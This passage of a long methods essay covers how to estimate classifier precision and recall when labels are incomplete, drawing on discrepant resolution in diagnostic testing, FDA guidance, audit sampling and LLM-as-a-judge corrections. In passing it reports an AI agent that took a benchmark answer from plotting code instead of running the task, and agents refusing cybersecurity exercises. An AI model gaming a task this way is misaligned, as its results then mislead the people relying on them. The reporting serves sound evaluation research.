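Two panels of doctors then reviewed the records of these 139 patients and 11 others, and a haematologist with over 20 years' experience made the final decisions. All 150 patients had been flagged. Five of the 139 had confirmed myelofibrosis that the diagnostic codes had missed. For the remaining 134, the paper's table lists 46 in whom doctors had excluded the disease, 8 suspected cases and 80 of unknown status. The paper's text gives lower numbers, which do not add up to 139. The other 11 patients were at low risk or had too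 little data.

Counting the five confirmed cases as correct raises precision from 14.7% to about 17.6%. If all eight suspected cases also had the disease, precision would be about 22%. The true figure could be higher, because many patients never had the tests. But even among the 51 patients with a definite answer, only five had the disease, and doctors tend to test the patients they are most worried about.

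A rough calculation would have predicted this result. The hospitals had 233 confirmed cases among more than 3.3 million patients, or about 7 per 100,000. If undiagnosed cases were as common as diagnosed ones, the 110,000 patients would include about eight undiagnosed cases. The number may be somewhat higher, because the team chose these patients to match the known patients' ages, and the disease mostly affects older people. But for half of the 150 flagged patients to have undiagnosed myelofibrosis, undiagnosed cases would have to be about ten times as common as diagnosed ones.

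The paper reports that most of the flagged patients whose biopsies had ruled out myelofibrosis turned out to have a related blood disease. Such a flag might be useful to a doctor, but it is still a false positive for a classifier meant to detect myelofibrosis.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, found a similar excess of wrong flags from GPT-5. They tested whether a language model trained on patients' notes would reveal sensitive diagnoses. They used GPT-5 to classify whether each note the model generated disclosed a given diagnosis, such as depression or HIV. As a check, one author labelled a random sample of 300 generated notes without seeing GPT-5's classifications.

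GPT-5 had labeled 51 of the 300 positive, including all 32 that the author considered positive. The author disagreed with the other 19 (37% of the 51). GPT-5 had cited only symptoms for 18 of the 51, and 15 of those labels were wrong. Of the remaining 33, four were wrong.

An annotator then reviewed every positive verdict that rested on symptoms alone and changed 890 of the 1,084 on generated notes (82%) to negative. GPT-5 had also produced the reference labels for the patients, and 118 of the 186 symptom-only positives among those (63%) became negative. This larger review could only remove positives, because it included no negative verdicts. But the blind, random sample had given almost the same error rate (15 of 18, or 83%), which makes the 82% much more believable.

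Some of this was a difference of definition. GPT-5 was instructed to answer "positive" if a reader could reasonably guess the diagnosis, and its instructions listed symptoms as evidence. The author counted only notes that asserted the diagnosis. The aim was to measure disclosed diagnoses, so these flags were wrong. In the study by Selvam and Ghosh, the classifier also applied a broader definition than the person did, but its flags were right because the researchers wanted the broader definition.

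A classifier can also miss what people find. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders by chat for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate passed or failed each conversation, and an analyst separately read the full transcripts. In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems the analyst identified. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that human review confirmed.

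Finding many of the defects required comparing different parts of a conversation. In one scenario, a customer asked the price of a coffee, asked two questions about caffeine and strength, and then told the agent to confirm the order. By then the agent could have lost track of which order the customer meant.

Poor design largely caused the low recall. A language model also scored the agent's tone, personalisation and understanding of the customer in each conversation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. It added notes to 125 of 220 conversations. By a keyword count, 114 notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the model filed 113 of these under tone because it had no better category. The gate ignored the scores and notes, because it failed a conversation only when the software crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The keyword count doesn't show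 how many notes were correct, but the model evidently detected more problems than the gate recorded.

The first human reports were not always reliable either. In a later batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check meant to refute them confirmed only 85 (58%). Without that check, Zhang and colleagues would have recorded the gate as missing dozens of problems that may not have existed.

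### When to suspect the labels and when the classifier

Three of the studies report enough to separate the quality of the classifier from the quality of the labels:

| | Apparent false positives found correct | Measured precision | Corrected precision | Share of correct flags that already had a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barami and colleagues | 51% | 37% | 67% | 55% |
| Karmefors Idvall and colleagues, laboratory rules | 2 of 4 | 92% | 96% | 96% |
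| Sycz and colleagues | 3% | 15% | 18% | 84% |

In the first two rows, about half of the apparent false positives were correct, but for different reasons. The autism annotators had missed nearly half of what the classifier correctly found. The infection reviewers had missed very little, but the rules also made so few mistakes that two missed labels were enough to account for half of the disagreements. With P for true precision and q for the share of correct flags that already had a label, as in the previous section,

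share of apparent false positives that are correct = P(1 − q) / (1 − Pq).

The numerator is the share of all flags that are correct but unlabelled, and the denominator is the share that are unlabelled. The formula leaves out wrongly added labels. It shows that if a second check finds half of the apparent false positives correct, one can infer little about the labels or the classifier without also knowing the measured precision.

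Prevalence limits how many positives the reviewers can have missed. The next table gives the expected share of apparent false positives that are actually positive, assuming the classifier finds 90% of positives, both those the reviewers labelled and those they missed.

| Prevalence | Specificity 99%, reviewers find 70% | Specificity 99%, reviewers find 95% | Specificity 95%, reviewers find 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
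| 20% | 87% | 53% | 57% |
| 3.5% | 49% | 14% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

When a fifth of the items are positive, half of the apparent false positives can be positives that even careful reviewers missed. When only one item in a thousand is positive, nearly all the apparent false positives are the classifier's mistakes, even if reviewers miss 30% of positives, unless the classifier has extremely high specificity. At 99.9% specificity, about a fifth of its apparent false positives would be true positives.

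Before blaming the labels, a team can work out how many positives the reviewers must have missed. Suppose the reviewers labelled 100 positives and the classifier has 300 apparent false positives. If half of these are correct, the reviewers missed at least 150 positives and found at most 40% of the total. That is believable when reviewers are looking for brief movements in hours of video or a long list of relations in an article, but it would be surprising for a short, explicit checklist that they had time to complete.

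The evidence behind a flag also helps show whether it is right. GPT-5's verdicts were usually right when it had evidence beyond symptoms and usually wrong otherwise. Some of GPT-5.2's mistakes on the multiple sclerosis notes likewise came from relying on indirect evidence, such as a prescription. A flag deserves more trust when it is based on something specific that a reviewer could easily have missed, like the small bleeds in the Stockholm brain scans or one sentence in a long note. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, flags were more likely to be right when the models were highly confident, but the original label was still correct in up to a third of the cases where confidence was above 95%.

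## Why checking only the disagreements biases the score

Barami and colleagues drew their sample from all four cells of the two-by-two table, but many teams re-examine only the items on which the classifier and the labels disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis. A laboratory runs a new test and an older reference test on every specimen, re-tests only the specimens on which the two disagree, and scores the new test against the updated results. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) traces the practice to at least 1984 and lists studies that used it for chlamydia, tuberculosis, hepatitis C and many other infections.

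The motive for checking only the disagreements is reasonable. Cell culture, the traditional reference test for chlamydia, almost never gives a false positive but misses some infections. A more sensitive test is therefore marked wrong when it detects those infections, just as a classifier is marked wrong when it finds something the reviewers overlooked.

### Scores that can only rise

Alonzo and Pepe work through data on 324 patients tested for chlamydia at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test, an enzyme immunoassay, was positive for 27 patients, and culture was positive for 20 of them. Culture was also positive for three patients who had tested negative on the new test. PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA, was then used to settle the ten disagreements. It found chlamydia in four of the seven samples that were positive only on the new test, and in two of the three that were positive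 only on culture.

| New test | Against culture | After re-testing the 10 disagreements | After also testing the 294 agreed negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20/23 = 87.0% | 24/26 = 92.3% | 24/29 = 82.8% |
| Precision | 20/27 = 74.1% | 24/27 = 88.9% | 24/27 = 88.9% |
| Specificity | 97.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The last column uses what Alonzo and Pepe call a composite reference standard. A patient counts as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, regardless of the new test's result. PCR detected chlamydia in two of the 294 samples that were negative on both other tests, and those two samples lowered the new test's recall by about six points. The rest of the drop comes from one sample that was positive by culture but negative by PCR, which the composite standard counts as infected.

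Re-testing the disagreements raised all three scores, and it could not have lowered any of them. Suppose that a items are flagged and labelled positive, b are flagged only, c are labelled positive only, and d are neither. A re-check decides that x of the b items are positive after all and that y of the c items are negative. The new scores are

precision = (a + x) / (a + b)

recall = (a + x) / (a + x + c − y)

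specificity = (d + y) / (d + y + b − x).

Setting x and y to zero gives the original scores, and any larger value leaves each score the same or higher. A re-check can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse, because nobody re-checks the agreements.

Re-testing only the disputed samples can't lower the new test's measured accuracy, even when most of the results contradict it. In *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis*, DNA sequencing agreed with the new test on only three of 11 disputed urine samples. Those three then counted as correct, while the other eight still counted as errors.

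### Settling the disputes with a coin

Re-checking only the disagreements can raise the score even if the re-check is no better than guessing. In McAdam's example from 2000, a coin toss settles 40 disputed results, and both sensitivity and specificity improve. The FDA guidance on diagnostic tests makes the same point about a coin flip.

Classifier A, from the example with 10,000 items, has 74 apparent false positives, 54 of which are actually correct. If a coin flip decides each one, about 37 will be counted as correct, and A's measured precision will rise from 126/200, or 63%, to 163/200, or 81.5%. This is closer to its true precision of 90%. But if all 74 flags had been real mistakes, true precision would have been 63%, and the coin flips would still have raised the measured figure to 81.5%. A higher score after a re-check is therefore evidence that the labels were wrong only if the re-check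 was accurate.

When positives are rare, even a re-reviewer who is much more accurate than chance can make the precision estimate worse. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are positive, and a classifier flags 90 of them along with 999 negatives. Reviewers labelled 63 of the 90 as positive, so measured precision is 63/1,089, or 5.8%, while true precision is 90/1,089, or 8.3%. A re-reviewer then recognises all 27 missed positives but also accepts 5% of the 999 negatives, about 50, as positive. Corrected precision is now 140/1,089, or 12.9%, which is further from the true 8.3% than the original 5.8% was.

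If a re-reviewer restores every missed label among the flags, the correction makes measured precision more accurate only when they accept fewer wrong flags than the number of labels they restore. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that a low share of positive samples affects the size of the bias, particularly for sensitivity and precision.

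### Positives that stay hidden

If the re-check of classifier A is perfect, it confirms 54 of the 74 flags, and measured precision becomes the correct 90%. But measured recall, which was correct at 90% before the re-check, rises to 180/194, or 92.8%. The labels now include the 126 positives that A and the reviewers both found, the 54 that only A found and the 14 that only the reviewers found. The six positives that both A and the reviewers missed are still labelled negative, so they are left out of the recall calculation.

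The table adds two cases from the same example. In the first, the reviewers also wrongly labelled 40 negatives as positive, and A flagged four of these too. The second uses classifier B, which finds few of the positives the reviewers missed.

| | Score | True | Against the labels | After a perfect re-check of every disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | Precision | 90% | 63% | 90% |
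| | Recall | 90% | 90% | 92.8% |
| Classifier A, 40 wrongly added labels | Precision | 90% | 65% | 92% |
| | Recall | 90% | 72% | 92.9% |
| Classifier B | Precision | 90% | 86.7% | 90% |
| | Recall | 67.5% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

B misses 65 of the 200 positives, and the reviewers also missed 55 of those. Even a perfect re-check of B's disagreements with the reviewers doesn't include those 55, so B appears to have slightly better recall than A even though it finds 45 fewer positives. A team that compares classifiers this way scores each one against a different set of labels. If the team instead applied the corrections from both re-checks to a single set, B's recall would drop to between 68% and 70%, because the extra positives A found would count as misses for B.

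### The dispute of the late 1990s

According to Alonzo and Pepe, Hadgu published the first concerns about discrepant resolution in 1996, after laboratories had used it for more than a decade. Over the next two years, Hadgu, Miller, and Lipman and Astles showed with algebra and worked examples that the method inflates sensitivity and specificity even when the re-test is perfect. Alonzo and Pepe also object on principle that the standard for judging a test should not depend on that test's own results. In discrepant resolution it does, because the new test helps decide which samples are re-tested.

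Green and colleagues replied in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998). They compared the bias from discrepant resolution with the bias from leaving culture results uncorrected, under conditions typical of the new DNA-based chlamydia tests. Discrepant resolution biased specificity estimates only slightly, and generally less than culture did. For sensitivity, the result depended critically on whether culture ever gave a false positive.

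A few wrong positive labels can have a large effect on classifier A's measured recall. Green and colleagues describe a version of the method that re-tests only the samples that the new test flagged and the reference did not. In the case with 40 wrongly added labels, that version would leave 36 of them in place as apparent misses, and A's recall would be 184/234, or 79%. Re-checking every disagreement gives 92.9%, while the true value is 90%.

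Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, concluded that neither side could be right in general. The resolved scores are never lower than the uncorrected ones, but either may be closer to the truth. Their own invented example and one in the FDA guidance come out differently:

| | Score | Uncorrected | Every disagreement resolved | True |
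|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 220 patients | Recall | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| | Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Hawkins and colleagues, 3,000 samples | Recall | 90.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |
| | Specificity | 40.0% | 61.3% | 53.1% |

Measured recall starts at about 90% in both examples. In the first, both tests missed six of the 51 infected patients, and resolving the disagreements moves measured recall further from its true value. In the second, both tests missed only about 3% of the positives, and resolving the disagreements moves it closer. Nobody could tell these cases apart by studying the disagreements, because the cases differ in the samples on which the tests agreed.

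Specificity improved in both examples, as Green and colleagues would have expected. A few hidden positives barely affect specificity when negatives far outnumber positives. In the clinic data, Alonzo and Pepe calculate that specificity would still be 98% if PCR had found chlamydia in half of the 294 agreed negatives. But recall would fall from 88.9% to 66.7% if PCR had found it in just nine.

Defenders of checking only the disagreements therefore have the better case on specificity, and on precision when the re-check is accurate and few agreed positives are wrong. They also have a case on recall when the reference contains many wrong positives and someone checks both kinds of disagreement. The critics are right about recall when the new test and the reference tend to miss the same things, which is a serious worry for classifiers trained on the same reviewers' labels.

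### What the FDA recommends

The FDA put the question to a joint meeting of four advisory panels in February 1998, issued draft guidance in 2003 and published the final version in 2007. In the final guidance, which isn't binding, the FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. It advises manufacturers not to use results altered by the method to estimate sensitivity, specificity or even agreement.

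The FDA says estimates can be unbiased only if the re-test qualifies as a reference standard and the laboratory applies it to at least some of the samples on which the first two tests agreed. Repeating either original test on the disputed samples gives no useful information.

Using a reference standard to re-test only the samples on which two tests disagree shows which test is right more often. In the FDA's example, the re-test agreed with the new test on eight of the nine disputed samples. The re-test can't show how much better the new test is, because that also depends on the other 211 samples, seven of which both tests got wrong. The FDA's guidance allows manufacturers to report these results next to the original two-by-two table, as long as they don't use them to change the table.

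The guidance also warns against a less obvious version of the problem, in which the new test is one of several that together define the reference. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a systematic review, describes a study that compared four tests and counted a patient as infected if at least two were positive. Each test's result therefore helped set the reference it was judged against. The same problem arises when a team scores a language model against the majority vote of a group of models that includes it.

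Studies still use discrepant resolution. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, it raised a new test's measured precision from 71.0% to 84.3% and its specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%. *Evaluation of the QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports 21 disagreements between two test panels. Further evidence supported the new panel on nine of them (five apparent false positives and four apparent misses). For seven samples too small to re-test, the researchers kept the hospital's original result.

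### Re-reading only a model's mistakes

Machine learning teams do the same when they review a model's apparent mistakes, correct any wrong labels and report a better score. These reviews help teams learn why a model fails. Vasudevan and colleagues, for example, reviewed 676 ImageNet mistakes and separated faulty labels from confusions that no careful person would make. But a review of mistakes can't find cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way.

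Guo provides the data to estimate how common those cases are. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, disagreed with the original label on about a quarter of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. A careful relabelling found that the original label was wrong for 28% of those disagreements, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. ResNet-50 therefore disagreed with a wrong label on about 7% of the set and agreed with one on about 4%. A team that rechecked only the disagreements would miss more than a third of the wrong labels, and the model's measured accuracy would still be about four points too high.

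Guo studied a related practice, in which benchmark builders keep only the images that current models get wrong, on the theory that these are hard. This screening also collects wrong labels, because a model that correctly recognises the object in a mislabelled image is always marked wrong. Guo ran 482 screens of varying strictness. Each time the share of surviving images halved, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. In the strictest screen, which kept only the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, most labels were faulty. Only 11% of the surviving images were the hard cases benchmark builders want, namely correctly labelled photographs of a single object in which no classifier named anything that was there.

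Screens like this work well for finding bad labels, about as well as ranking the photographs by how little confidence the classifiers have in the label. But the strictest screen contained only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels, by a calculation from Guo's figures. The other four-fifths were on photographs where at least one classifier agreed with the label. A team can use the failures to decide where to look first, but they are a poor basis for correcting a classifier's score.

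Selecting images that a model got wrong can raise the share of wrong labels, but careful human selection may bring it back down. ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, from which people picked clear pictures of single objects. When one annotator labelled a sample of these blind for Guo's study, 10% of the dataset's labels in the sample were found to be wrong (with a margin of 5% to 16%), no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

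When Guo used two AI models as judges, the figure was only 4.0%, and the models missed most of the errors that the annotator found. A team may have the same problem if it uses one model to decide who is right when another model disagrees with the labels. Alonzo and Pepe were particularly concerned about re-tests that make the same kinds of error as the new test, since these confirm its mistakes and inflate its score further.

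### When re-reviewers know what the classifier decided

People who see a machine's verdict before reaching their own sometimes accept it without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. In a re-review, this turns some of the classifier's real mistakes into apparent successes. If the original labels are otherwise repaired correctly, then

corrected precision = P + (1 − P)e,

where P is true precision and e is the share of the classifier's mistakes that the re-reviewer accepts. With e at 30%, a classifier with a true precision of 90% would score 93%, and one with a true precision of 50% would score 65%. Automation bias therefore helps the worst classifiers most and makes the gap between good and bad ones look smaller.

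Wang and Sang's study of tool calls gives some idea of how large automation bias might be. Precision was 0.950 in the re-check that showed only the disputed passages and 0.900 under the later procedure, which could also go against the classifier. But the judges and the rules for choosing outputs also changed, so the five-point difference is not a clean measurement of automation bias.

ImageNet's two relabelling projects differ in a similar way. One asked raters to accept or reject classes that models had proposed, and put the share of wrong original labels at 15.7%. The other asked annotators to mark every noticeable object from scratch, and put the share at 11.1%. Raters who start from a model's suggestions might be more likely to judge the original label wrong. But the projects also set their annotators different tasks, and they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86%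 of the photographs. Guo's comparison was not designed to explain the gap.

Seeing the machine's output can also bias reviewers against it. The arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' London study overruled many of the AI program's correct flags. A re-reviewer who has seen many false alarms may also start dismissing flags too quickly. This makes the direction of the bias hard to predict, which is another reason to hide the machine's verdict.

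### Making a re-check fair

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) says that the people who supply the reference labels for checking a scanner should ideally know neither the scanner's output nor the result the researchers expect. It also recommends that researchers who validate their own scanner put the samples in random order.

Even if the classifier's verdicts are hidden, a re-reviewer who receives only the 74 apparent false positives can guess that the classifier flagged every one. Mixing in items on which the classifier and the labels agreed, both positive and negative, removes that clue and also lets the team test the re-reviewer. If the re-reviewer marks many of the agreed negatives as positive, either the original reviewers missed many positives or the re-reviewer is too quick to mark items positive, and a third person can find out which.

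In a long transcript, a blind reviewer may overlook the same line that the first reviewer did. Dubois and colleagues advise developers to have a scanner cite the passage behind each verdict, because this reduces false claims and makes the verdict easier for people to check. However, a reviewer who sees the citation also knows what the scanner decided. A possible compromise is to have the scanner pick out the most suspicious passage in every transcript, flagged or not, and show the reviewer that passage and the full transcript without the verdict.

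The guide also tells teams whose scanner reports only positive detections to sample and review transcripts that it did not flag. Its running example examines how often AI agents refused to carry out cybersecurity exercises. An initial search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few cases. Reading transcripts directly then revealed clear refusals that contained none of the obvious words, which a review of only the flagged transcripts would have missed.

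Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at disagreements, for instance between a language model and a keyword search, to improve a scanner during development. To measure how well the finished scanner works, they recommend a sample that covers every category of its output, including uncertain cases. Keeping development and measurement separate avoids most of the problems with discrepant resolution.

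The fewer positives the classifier and the reviewers have both missed, the more agreed negatives must be checked to find one. Classifier A and the reviewers agree that 9,786 items are negative, but six of these are positive. A random sample of 500 would have a 73% chance of containing none of the six. For classifier B, 55 of the 9,840 agreed negatives are positive, and a sample of the same size would have about a 94% chance of containing at least one. Sampling can also reduce the total number of careful tests needed. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, 800 tests spread equally over the four cells, with each cell weighted by its size, estimate recall as precisely as about 1,450 tests on unselected samples.

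Teams also need to decide before they see the results which items go to re-review, what counts as positive, who has the final say and when the checking stops. Otherwise they can keep checking for as long as the score improves. The FDA similarly asks experts who construct a new reference standard to do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

One of those rules should cover items that remain unclear. For tests that can give an uncertain result, the FDA suggests calculating the scores twice, once counting the uncertain results as positive and once as negative. A team can do the same with uncertain labels. If a re-reviewer found that classifier A was clearly right on 44 of its 74 apparent false positives and clearly wrong on 15, and could not decide the other 15, the team would report a precision of between 85% and 92.5%. Leaving out the 15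 undecided items would give 91.9%, close to the top of that range.

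## Estimating accuracy when no set of labels is complete

A fair re-check covers only some of the items, and even careful reviewers miss some positives. Statisticians can still estimate a classifier's true precision and recall from incomplete labels, but every method needs something beyond those labels, such as a carefully checked random sample, known error rates for the reviewers, or an assumption about how one reviewer's misses relate to another's. Methods that require less checking generally rely on more assumptions.

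### Audit samples

An audit sample is a set of items that a team draws at random, with known probabilities, and checks carefully. It includes items from all four cells of the two-by-two table, and usually a larger share of the small cells, because most positives are there. To undo this imbalance, the team weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, a method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. If somebody checks 25 of the 500 items in a cell, each had a 5% chance of selection and counts as 20 items. Then

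estimated recall = total weight of the flagged positives / total weight of all positives.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as scanners this way. The models read transcripts of AI agents working on benchmark tasks and looked for four kinds of flaw in the benchmarks. In one task, an agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels in the resulting plot. The labels were also in the plotting code, so the agent read them there and never ran the programs.

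Because such flaws were rare, the team aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark for each kind of flaw. People graded each transcript from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more counted as positive.

| Flaw | Positives in the sample | Found by GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's weighted recall (95% interval) | Sonnet 4.6's weighted recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can get at the answer | 62 | 52 (84%) | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) |
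| Unclear answer format | 20 | 14 (70%) | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) |
| Task open to guessing | 19 | 18 (95%) | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) |
| Broken tools | 10 | 9 (90%) | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) |

GPT-5.4 found 14 of the 20 transcripts with an unclear answer format, but its estimated recall is only 25%. The six it missed came from large groups of unflagged transcripts, and people had checked only a small share of those groups. Each missed transcript was therefore weighted to represent about seven times as many transcripts as each one it found.

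Weighting corrects for how the transcripts were chosen but not for mistakes in the grades. Mohl and colleagues warn that long transcripts are hard to grade and that the human graders may have missed some flaws. The graders of these test transcripts could also see the scanners' output, which points to the evidence in a flagged transcript but doesn't help them find a flaw that the scanners overlooked. Hidden positives are therefore more likely among the unflagged transcripts, which would make the recall figures too high.

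Seeing the scanners' output could also have biased the graders towards the scanners' verdicts. The graders had reviewed an earlier set of transcripts without it. On the first flaw in the table, agreement with the graders (measured by weighted kappa) fell from 0.50 in the earlier set to 0.40 in the test set for GPT-5.4, but rose from 0.42 to 0.57 for Sonnet 4.6. These changes show no consistent bias, but the two sets also covered different tasks and partly different benchmarks.

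### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose that a team reads a random sample of transcripts and finds no flaws. How many must it have read to be confident that fewer than 5% contain one? If exactly 5% do and the reviewers catch 80% of them, each transcript has a 4% chance of producing a find. The chance of no finds in n transcripts is 0.96ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.96 = 73.4.

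Mohl and colleagues recommend reviewing about 75 transcripts. Reviewers who caught every flaw would need only 59, and a scanner that catches half of the flaws would need about 120. The calculation assumes that the transcripts are independent and that somebody verifies every reported flaw, so false alarms don't count.

Estimating a scanner's recall takes far more work, because recall is measured only on positives. The researchers calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed positives for a margin of roughly 8.5 percentage points. If a tenth of transcripts are positive, people would have to read about 1,000 to find that many. Even with the deliberately unbalanced sample, the researchers had fewer than 100 confirmed positives for every flaw.

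A team needs to check even more items when positives are as rare as in the 10,000-item example. Classifier A flags 200 items, 180 of them positive, and the reviewers labelled 140 of the 200 positives. Suppose a team checks all 214 items that have a flag or a label and correctly identifies 194 positives. It also checks a sample of 500 of the 9,786 items that have neither, so each sampled item represents about 20. Only six of the 9,786 are positive. Most samples of 500 will contain none of the six, which gives an estimated recall of 180/194, or 93%. The estimate is 84% if the sample contains one and 77% if it contains two, so no sample of this size can give the true figure of 90%.

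An interval is more informative. If none of n random items is positive, the team can be 95% confident that the share of positives is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. Here that limit is 0.6% of 9,786 items, or about 59 positives, so A's recall could be as low as 180/(194 + 59) = 71%. If the checkers recognise only 80% of those hidden positives, about 73 could remain, and recall could be as low as 67%. To raise the lower limit from 71% to 85%, the team would have to check about 1,650 items and find no positives. With six positives among the 9,786, the chance of finding none is only about one in three.

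*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) shows how small samples can give misleading recall estimates when a search misses most of the relevant documents. In one example, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3% are relevant. True recall is 25%. Someone then checks 100 random documents from each part. On average, three of the 100 left-behind documents are relevant, which gives an estimate close to the true recall. If six are relevant, estimated recall drops to about 14%, but if only one is, it rises to about 50%. About one sample in 20 contains none, and recall then appears to be 100%. Because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates, the average estimate is 31%.

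Webber adds that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to keep the sample small, since a small sample is less likely to contain a relevant document they missed. Reporting a confidence interval removes that incentive because the interval widens as the sample shrinks. The interval in use at the time assumed that errors were equally likely in both directions, and it too often did not contain the true recall. Webber recommends using the sample from each part of the collection to simulate many plausible totals of relevant documents in that part, calculating recall for each pair of totals, and reporting the range of the middle 95% of the results.

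A team can also save work by sampling more heavily where it expects positives, for example just below the classifier's threshold. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides the items into groups and also varies the chance of selection within each group. Under mild conditions, this combination gives a smaller average squared error than either technique alone. With the right weights, a bad guess about where the positives are makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. But a guess based on the classifier's own scores will do little to find positives that the classifier scores very low.

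### Correcting for known error rates

If a team already knows how often its reviewers make mistakes, it can estimate the number of positives without checking more items. Let r be the reviewers' recall, s their specificity, p the true prevalence and L the share of items that they label positive. Those labels go to the positives they recognise and to the negatives they mislabel:

L = rp + (1 − s)(1 − p).

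Solving for p gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (L + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

In the 10,000-item example, L is 1.4%, r is 70% and s is 100%, so p is 1.4%/0.7 = 2%, or 200 positives. This estimate depends heavily on specificity. If s is 99.5%, it falls to about 130 positives, and if s is 98.6%, it falls to zero, because wrongly added labels alone would account for all 140 positive labels. An error in recall changes the estimate less. With s at 100%, an r of 60% gives 233 positives and an r of 80% gives 175.

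The team can also apply the formula separately to the flagged and unflagged items, provided that the reviewers recognise the same share of positives in both groups. For classifier A, 126 of the flagged items and 14 of the unflagged ones have labels. Dividing both by 0.7 gives 180 and 20 positives, so recall is 90%, which is correct. Classifier B flagged 150 items, of which 130 have labels. Dividing by 0.7 gives 186 positives among 150 items, which is impossible. The reviewers had labelled 96% of the positives that B found, so the 70% doesn't apply to them. The error is obvious here, but a smaller mismatch would produce a plausible wrong answer.

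Several recent papers apply the formula to language models that grade other models' answers, with "correct answer" in place of "positive". *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way as above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With this judge, a model that is always wrong would score 30%, one that is right half the time 60%, and a perfect one 90%. Raw scores therefore overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. The formula corrects a raw score of 60% to (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 50%.

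The denominator, r + s − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the formula divides by J, a small J turns a slight chance error in the raw score into a large error in the corrected score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice biology questions with a known answer key. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the questions, and Mistral Large judged the answers. J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's.

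| Method | Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction made a wrong answer much worse because it assumed that the judge was equally reliable for both models. Using separate judge error rates for each model removed that assumption, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

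PPI++ starts from the share of correct answers in a human-checked sample. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's average score on the remaining answers and on that sample. The fraction is smaller when the judge is less informative, which limits the harm a poor judge can do. In this test, PPI++ picked the right model but overestimated its lead. It also requires a separate human-checked sample for each model.

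In Fiedler's mathematics test, the raw verdicts also produced a false gap between two models that were almost equally accurate. The shared correction made this gap larger, even though the judge's reliability didn't clearly differ between the models. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and weakening the conclusion when J is low or differs between models.

When a judge scores agents, its error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that error rates measured on one agent don't generally carry over to another. It advises correcting scores only where the checked sample covers the agent being scored, and otherwise reporting a range.

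### Estimating the total from the overlap of two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and fishing again. If 70% of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about 70% of all the fish. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish were caught both times, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for labels if one treats the reviewers and the classifier as two searches for the same positives.

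The reviewers found 140 positives and classifier A found 180, including 126 that the reviewers also found. The estimated total is 140 × 180/126 = 200, which is correct. The team must first check A's flags, because counting all 200 of them as positives would raise the estimate to 222. Classifier B found 135 positives, 130 of which the reviewers also found, so the estimate is 140 × 135/130, or about 145. This estimate is too low because B tends to miss the same positives as the reviewers, which makes the overlap large even though many positives remain unfound.

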